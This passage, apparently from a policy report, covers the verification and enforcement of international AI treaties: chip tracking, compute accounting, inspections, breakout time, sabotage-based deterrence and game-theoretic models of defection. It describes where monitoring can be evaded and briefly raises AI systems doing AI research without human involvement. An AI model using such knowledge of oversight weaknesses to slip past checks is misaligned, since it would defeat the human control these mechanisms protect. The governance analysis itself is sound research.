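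The main risk of a low compute cap, at least at first, is that it will stop safe systems. But if officials leave the cap unchanged while algorithms improve, the main risk gradually becomes that it will allow a dangerous one. If they keep lowering the cap to prevent this, they will have to stop smaller and smaller projects, most of which will have nothing to do with superintelligence.

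## How compliance would be verified

Few governments would hold back their own AI companies without a way to verify that rivals were doing the same. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 survey of the options, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI assume that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. They want checks and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years. They think weaker checks are still useful, especially in combination.

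Under a shutdown treaty, inspectors would have to locate existing chips, track new ones, check what the chips are doing and confirm that banned research has stopped. A failure in an early step weakens the later ones, because inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing if they have not found it.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors need a register of who owns which chips and where the chips are, and they need to check enough of them to trust the register. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit, look for a random sample of the listed chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this is technically possible today. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

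Public records can help identify chips that a government leaves out of a register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always show which building they are in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

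Satellites can find the biggest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

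The table combines these findings with the speed assumed earlier for an H100, which is 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation.

| Size of undeclared site (H100-equivalents) | Chance of detection without deliberate concealment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 4 weeks | 40 years |
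| 100 | Very low | 9 months | 400 years |

Whether the hundredfold aim would provide enough protection depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. If it takes as much as Grok 4 did, limiting a cheat to 1,000 chips instead of 100,000 would lengthen training from five months to 40 years. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, the same reduction would lengthen it from seven hours to four weeks, which would hardly stop anyone. In either case, satellites alone can't limit a cheat to 1,000 chips.

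Detection is harder still when a government hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they think detecting such sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. But their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because they expect searches to work well only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

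Military sites are especially hard to verify. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that even a government that declares all its chips has to convince its rivals that its secret facilities contain no others.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track. Inspectors need production records from the factories and proof that each chip reached a supervised site. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of this production, three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. They are fairly confident in this part of verification, partly because governments could halt production if tracking failed.

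Tracking chips after they leave the factory is harder, but the United States already has to do some of this to enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that could be ready within about a year. It rates three ways of locating chips as highly effective: visiting the site, asking the owner to send in randomly chosen chips at short notice, and timing a chip's replies to a trusted server.

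In the timing method, a server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which proves its identity by signing its reply with a secret cryptographic key stored in the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't track chips in transit.

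Researchers have built a basic location check for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could meet the requirements. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia has not confirmed this.

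A check that works against smugglers may not be good enough to verify a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive. Scher and Thiergart ask whether it would withstand a powerful government that physically possesses the chip, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough. In 2024 they estimated that secure enough chips were at least two years away. On-site inspections can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to deceive inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China.

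### Checking what the chips are doing

A supervised data centre could still hide a prohibited training run among its ordinary work. To rule this out, inspectors can use compute accounting. The operator keeps a log of every job, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They then check that the remaining, unverified work is too small to contain a violation:

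u · N · s · t < C

Here u is the unverified share of the work, N the number of chips, s the FLOP each performs per second, t the time in seconds and C the cap. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would therefore have to verify more than 99% of the work at such a site. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they could leave almost 80% unverified. If several sites could share a training run, inspectors would have to apply the limit to all of them together.

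Inspectors could also restrict how much data flows in and out of a group of chips. A chatbot exchanges small amounts of text with its users, but training across several clusters requires moving far more data. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow external one could answer users efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods, since it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

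Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine many such methods into six largely independent layers, so that one can catch a violation that another misses. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The researchers found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. The human layers need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

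Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. These less mature mechanisms include chips that count their own FLOP and cryptographic proof of what happened in a training run. On-chip counting could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

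Some of this work has moved from theory to pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a system it is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to rerun declared work. Amodo makes such equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. A government-funded team at the startup Lucid Computing tries to break verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence for later checks. A treaty would have to extend such methods from a few racks to millions of chips.

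Governments could act before these tools are ready by stationing inspectors inside data centres or, as a last resort, by switching chips off and checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that supervision of known chips can work. The main drawback of the immature technology is that people would lose the use of any chip whose work inspectors cannot verify.

### Checking that research has stopped

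Research is harder to inspect than chips because it can be done by a few people with some code and a small cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help, from embedded auditors to sting operations.

Inspectors would need to see code, experiment records and research plans at companies known to have the relevant expertise. Scher favours automated review, in which an AI system reads the code and reports only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. A second system could check whether anyone is using existing AI models to do banned research. Both systems would have to be reliable, and inspectors would need proof that the systems had covered everything. Human auditors could also work inside the companies, much as US regulators have kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

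Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects. A treaty could reward informants with 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, a right that inspectors already have at facilities covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

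Reviewing training methods could make secret research less useful. A small team might discover a better algorithm using a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit the discovery. If developers had to submit the code for every training run on a supervised cluster, reviewers could look for relevant methods that were unknown when the ban began. This would not catch a team with a large secret data centre, which is one reason Scher considers such sites the most difficult challenge.

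Governments could start whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering quickly, but checks on chip use need years of development. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. A legal ban might cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though Scher calls this estimate speculative. The remaining research could still matter, because Barnett found that half of the past inventions studied needed no more than eight H100s.

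Few people can advance frontier AI, so their disappearance into a secret project might attract attention. But AI systems are taking over more of the research. Once they can do most of it, a secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable model but far fewer experts, so whistleblowers and interviews would reveal much less.

Governments could also abuse these powers. An inspectorate that reads researchers' files and searches their offices could help a government suppress legitimate science or political opposition. Scher acknowledges this danger, which is smallest for whistleblower programmes.

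### What differs under a govern-up framework

Managed development requires inspectors to learn more about the models themselves. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to independently confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

Suppose states agree that companies may release a model only after testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. Foreign governments would want to know that a company tested the same model it released, that the test was as demanding as their own, and that the company acted on the result.

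Secure hardware could help with the first of these questions. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer could load the model's weights into it and the evaluator could load the test questions, without either seeing the other's material. The same technology could later confirm that the released product uses the weights that were tested. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against a powerful state.

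Comparing tests is as much a scientific problem as a technical one. Results depend on the tools and time a model gets, so two institutes would need to agree on both, and on the model version and scoring. Scoring is difficult even within one exercise. In the institutes' joint test of agents, human and software graders disagreed. Even if both countries get the same score, Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to work out whether a given score shows that a model is safe enough.

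To find out whether a company acted on its results, inspectors need internal test records, incident reports and conversations with staff. These checks need no new technology, but outside the EU they mostly depend on the company's consent. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Other foreign governments had to rely on what the testers and Anthropic chose to share.

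Companies have good reasons to limit access to their models, since anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without paying for its development. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. Amodo suggests that the parties agree on a short list of claims to check and keep everything else confidential, including the weights, customer data and test questions. This would work less well for a military model, since the result itself could be secret. For example, an evaluator who measures how well a model hacks also learns how capable the other state's cyberweapon is.

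### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Inspectors who learn enough to check compliance may also learn things that would help their government in a war, such as the inspected state's military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. A state can dispel fear of cheating by admitting inspectors, so that fear alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare.

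They express the problem as two limits on τ, the probability that monitoring detects cheating. If τ is too low, the inspected state will be tempted to cheat. If achieving a higher τ reveals too much, the inspecting state will prefer to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces. The two states can reach an agreement that relies on inspections only if:

τ_min ≤ τ_max

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on how much inspection it could safely accept. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

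Inspections have to be more intrusive if a successful cheat would gain a large advantage quickly, or if the prohibited item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods. They also reveal more if the same site holds other secrets.

Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared the United States would use the information they gathered to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which their spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and in a later book Vaynman also finds that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead rivals to accept intensive inspection.

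The argument has different implications for each check under a shutdown treaty. Chip factories are few, large and mostly commercial, so inspectors would learn little of military value there. Data centres are more sensitive because the same chips may hold model weights, customer data and military work. Banned research is probably the hardest case because it can happen almost anywhere and closely resembles permitted work. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear material at a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check that nobody is turning it into bombs.

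Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off without needing to know what they were running, so the harshest form of shutdown is easier to verify without exposing secrets than one that keeps useful services going. The MIRI draft would keep such services going, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among its risks. Verification under the draft must also be very likely to detect violations, because a state that secretly continued development while all others stopped might gain a decisive lead.

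The temptation to cheat is probably weaker under managed development. A state that skips a safety test gains less when its rivals are still building better models, so a lower probability of detection may be enough to deter it. But inspectors would examine the most valuable secrets directly. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones. One AI model can serve both purposes, so a test of the civilian product may also reveal a military capability.

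Better technology could make these conflicts less severe. If a device can confirm that a data centre is following the rules without revealing anything else, a state can accept more monitoring at less risk. Rivals have also accepted invasive monitoring before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed it at their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

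### How much of the machinery both models need

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. A government that wants developers to use certain safety techniques has to know who is training models and how. If it slows its own companies, it risks falling behind unless its rivals do the same, so it also needs to monitor training abroad.

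The two models would need largely the same kinds of tools, but perhaps very different levels of precision. An undeclared site would need only about 80 H100s to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a year, compared with about 8,000 for a 10^26 FLOP run. Under managed development, inspectors enforcing a licence requirement at the higher threshold could therefore concentrate on sites close to the size that satellites can detect. They could also leave most research alone and so avoid the checks that inspire the least confidence. But managed development depends much more than a shutdown treaty on reliable capability tests.

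Barnett makes an exception for governments that accept considerably less assurance, and therefore less safety. Comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful in a system based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety work.

Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. Courts and regulators can still punish a company that lies to its own government. But a rival government has little reason to trust the reported figures, so they are a weak basis for an agreement in which each country slows down only if the other does.

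## How the rules would be enforced

Once inspectors have found a violation, other governments have to make it stop. Stopping violations matters more under a shutdown treaty than under managed development, because a single successful violation could produce the system that the treaty is meant to prevent.

### From a complaint to an air strike

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the executive council, which can order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI chips, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which range from hacking a project to bombing it.

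| Measure, from mildest to most severe | Against a party to the treaty | Against a country outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Complaint, explanation and inspection | Pressure to join |
| Sanctions | Trade limits, frozen assets, visa bans | The same |
| Control of hardware | Loss of existing chips | No sales of AI chips or chipmaking machines |
| Disruption | Cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips | The same |
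| Force | Military strikes on AI hardware | The same |

Any party may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence. The party doesn't need the council's permission, though the council reviews the action afterwards. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not be a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

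The council could hardly punish its two founding members, the United States and China, because it decides by consensus and either could block a finding against itself. Each would have to restrain the other with its own sanctions, hackers and missiles. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website instead has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority, with no veto for the great powers. That council could formally condemn either country, but it would still depend on other governments to act.

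Similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions may help prevent abuse. They cite Iran as a precedent. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme in 2010. The UN lifted most of its sanctions after Iran accepted limits on the programme in 2015, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme and force Iran to negotiate it away have not so far succeeded. And unlike Iran, the two countries that lead in AI could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

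### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a party's decision to break an agreement and its possession of the prohibited system. Enforcement can prevent a breakout only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

If a government expelled the inspectors and took over data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass the MIRI draft's training cap within hours and match Grok 4's training compute in about five months, at the chip speeds assumed earlier. With a million H100-equivalents, and connections fast enough to use them together, matching Grok 4 would take about two weeks. Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, so these times show only how quickly a state could return to the training scale of 2025.

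Better algorithms would shorten the time further. If they improved threefold each year, as the draft assumes, a capability that took five months to reach at the start of the treaty would take between five and six days after three years. The draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this.

Under the draft's ordinary procedure, an accused government could take five days to answer and another 24 hours to admit inspectors, not counting the council's deliberations. Economic pressure takes far longer. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, nine years before the agreement that limited the programme. The draft therefore lets states skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". When a breakout could take only weeks, governments might treat almost any serious violation as an emergency, so force would no longer be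 a last resort.

Breakout is this fast because the draft leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues accept this to keep today's AI services running, although destroying the chips and their factories could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough. Keeping the chips in a few supervised sites would help other governments notice a takeover quickly and know which buildings to target. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty also requires a withdrawing country to hand over or disable its large clusters during a one-year notice period, so that it can't use a legal exit to prepare a breakout.

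### Outsiders and the UN Charter

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so both MIRI-linked drafts put pressure on outsiders mainly by restricting members' trade with them. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* version, members would need permission to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Even among members, sales of chipmaking machines would need approval based on the risk that the buyer would divert them or leave the treaty.

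Force is legally much harder to justify. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. One of the two main exceptions is Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council authorise sanctions or military action to maintain peace. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could authorise action against a small state's AI project but not against an American or Chinese one.

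The MIRI draft invokes the other exception, Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run is not an attack, and whoever runs it may not intend one. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the Charter, although Israel had claimed self-defence. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the danger from ASI may require pre-emption, which would stretch existing law considerably.

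Under the draft treaty, members would agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. Lawyers could still dispute whether this consent is valid, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict. A country that never signed could lawfully lose access to chips, but because it has not consented, an attack on its data centres would need one of the Charter's exceptions to the ban on force.

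### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Even without a treaty, states might restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain sole control of a superintelligence. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to make an all-out attempt at such control. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds.

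The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To make the arrangement more stable, governments would discuss in advance what might provoke an attack. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement. Governments would also build data centres away from cities and accept inspections meant to prevent attacks on sites that only run chatbots.

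Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research institute RAND, doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone. They argue that a threatened state would lose its project if it gave in, and would lose much the same thing if it continued and was attacked, so it may as well continue in case the attack fails or never comes.

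MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, adds that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Developers can restart training from a copy saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing. A rival would probably have to threaten targets beyond the AI project to deter a state that hoped for permanent dominance, and such threats make a larger war more likely.

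Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and one that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They also think a state that expected sabotage would not attempt the project. The first two points make a convincing case for slowing a rival, but they don't show that the rival would stop.

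Critics also object that the red line is unclear. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually without any single step that justifies an attack. Abecassis also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout caused by a cyberattack, whereas a company could automate its research in secret.

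AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals would watch chips and data centres but miss advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could overlook a real breakthrough, or it could mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Rivals would largely have the same fears and poor information without it, but a government that has promised to attack under certain conditions may feel more pressure to act on a false alarm.

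AI projects would also need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer observe and sabotage them, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

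Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack severely enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

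0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one person's estimates, and Delaney notes that the last two steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Even so, the estimates suggest that MAIM is too uncertain to be the only safeguard.

Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would also use resilience to deter conflict, without disrupting American progress in AI. This approach lowers the risk of preventive war but offers less to people who fear that no society could withstand a misaligned superintelligence.

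MAIM and a shutdown treaty could also support each other. Abecassis would move the red line from automated research to chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which rivals can observe much earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards verified agreements. The MIRI draft combines the two ideas by setting a numerical limit and permitting action against anyone who exceeds it.

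### Enforcement while development continues

Under managed development, the violator is usually a company, and a government with authority over it can impose penalties without risking war. National law is therefore the most direct tool, though a large company may easily afford a fine. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay at most $600 million, which it might accept to stay ahead. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more.

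Countries can also pressure foreign governments by restricting market access, as in Trager's plan for certified countries to refuse AI products from uncertified ones. This works best against companies that want to sell something. An army, or a developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research, would have no product to ban.

Belfield's proposal is based on supplying chips only to countries that meet agreed standards. This would affect military projects too, because they need the same hardware. A country that failed to meet the standards would lose access to new chips but keep the ones it had. Its next models would fall behind over several years, but it could keep running any model it had already trained. Suppliers would have to give up sales, and their governments would have to agree on when a country had failed to meet the standards.

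Publicity is the enforcement measure that requires the least money and agreement. An institute can publish a poor test result, and an international body can blacklist countries with weak rules. Bad publicity can hurt a company that depends on customers and investors, or a government that wants foreign investment. It has little effect on a secret project, and a company might advertise a finding that its model is unusually powerful.

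### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

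A government can therefore remove a leading model from use without a treaty or an international inspectorate, using powers created for another purpose. That weakens the claim that governments cannot control their AI companies. But the order came after Anthropic had built the models, and Anthropic restored them too soon afterwards for the withdrawal to have destroyed them. The order resembles a recall under a govern-up framework more than a shutdown treaty's ban on training.

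The case is much weaker evidence about rival states. Anthropic's headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States, where the government can take a company to court. The Commerce Department can stop American suppliers from selling chips to a Chinese developer, but it can't order that developer to withdraw a model. A 19-day interruption also doesn't show that Washington would hold back its own companies for years while China continued. Chinese officials could have seen that the models were no longer on sale, but not whether Anthropic or an American agency was still using them privately.

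### Whether states need to fear punishment

Scholars of international law and politics disagree about how much agreements depend on penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally try to keep their treaties, because governments sign agreements that suit their interests and officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to reconsider it each time. Chayes and Chayes attribute violations mainly to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore recommend clearer rules, open reporting, help resolving disputes and technical assistance. They think sanctions are costly, hard to organise and seldom worth the trouble.

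George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this record is misleading. States may comply because they have promised little. The paper defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs hardly any enforcement, but a deep one usually gives states more to gain by cheating and so needs a stronger threat of punishment. On this view, states' good record of complying with shallow treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with a deep one.

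Many of the problems Chayes and Chayes describe would arise under either model. A laboratory might miscount its FLOP, two governments might disagree about which research the treaty bans, and a poorer country might not have the staff to find every cluster within 120 days. Threatening sanctions over such mistakes would waste goodwill, and a military response would be far out of proportion. The MIRI draft provides for some of these problems by including a division to answer questions about the limits of banned research and a clarification process before any penalty. Chayes and Chayes also accept that some treaties can tolerate more violations than others. A single well-equipped secret project might defeat a ban on superintelligence, while a shared testing standard would still work despite a few late reports.

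Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument applies most strongly to the shutdown model. The MIRI draft's rollback of the largest training runs would be a very deep commitment for the United States and China. Companies' promises to publish safety policies are shallow by comparison, especially for companies that already had such policies, so having kept those promises is poor evidence that the same companies would obey an order to stop. A govern-up treaty with real licences could be shallow for years, then suddenly become deep when a regulator first refused to license a leading company's most valuable model. Its penalties would have to be strong enough to enforce that refusal, even if routine cases never needed them.

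A treaty's depth, or how much it requires governments to change their behavior, also depends on what they believe. If leaders in Washington and Beijing were convinced that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, they would want to stop anyway, and even a total ban would require little change. They would still need verification and some means of stopping a government that disagreed. Scher and colleagues want force available mainly for cases where someone wrongly believes that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial.

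## Why states would join or defect, and what past treaties show

A government deciding whether to break an agreement has to weigh what it could gain against the danger of the technology and the risk of punishment. A simple model shows how these three factors combine.

### A two-state model

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back, and one of them is deciding whether to cheat. Racing while the other holds back would bring it a gain G, such as a military or commercial lead. The state also sees a chance p that racing will end in a loss L, for example because it loses control of its own system. Inspectors catch cheating with probability d, and the penalty costs the cheat S. The state keeps the agreement when:

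pL + dS > G

The table uses illustrative numbers, with G = 10 and L = 100.

| Perceived chance of catastrophe (p) | Expected loss (pL) | Expected penalty needed (dS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | More than 9 |
| 5% | 5 | More than 5 |
| 20% | 20 | None |

At p = 5%, if inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must exceed 10, the entire gain from cheating, to deter it. At p = 20%, a government would expect to lose by cheating even without inspections. Because p is the government's own estimate, convincing evidence of danger can partly replace enforcement.

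Verification can also reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, so defecting is worth less.

### The fear of being left behind

The inequality assumes that the other state is holding back. A government can't be sure of that. If its rival is secretly racing, the danger remains and the government falls behind as well. Let c be the chance that the rival cheats successfully, and F the cost of being left behind. If a race is equally dangerous with one participant or two, joining the agreement is better than an open race when:

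(1 − c) · pL > c · F

If F is 50, again an illustrative number, a state that puts p at 20% should join only if c is below about 29%. If it puts p at 5%, the limit is about 9%. So a government that would never cheat may still refuse to sign, and it needs verification even where no penalties are needed under the first inequality.

Game theorists disagree about how serious this problem is. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather stop if it could count on the other to stop too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The paper assumes that governments care about their capability relative to a rival's, and that they fear immediate strategic defeat more than later misalignment.

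The two games follow from different assumptions about what states want. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cooperation could become possible as shared risks accumulate.

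*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must look before a state would pause. It measures the harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with a moderately uncertain outcome, in which the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

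| | Each of two equal rivals | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | Above 0.8 | Always | Above 1.8 |
| Pauses even if the other races | Above 2.2 | Above 0.3 | Above 4.1 |

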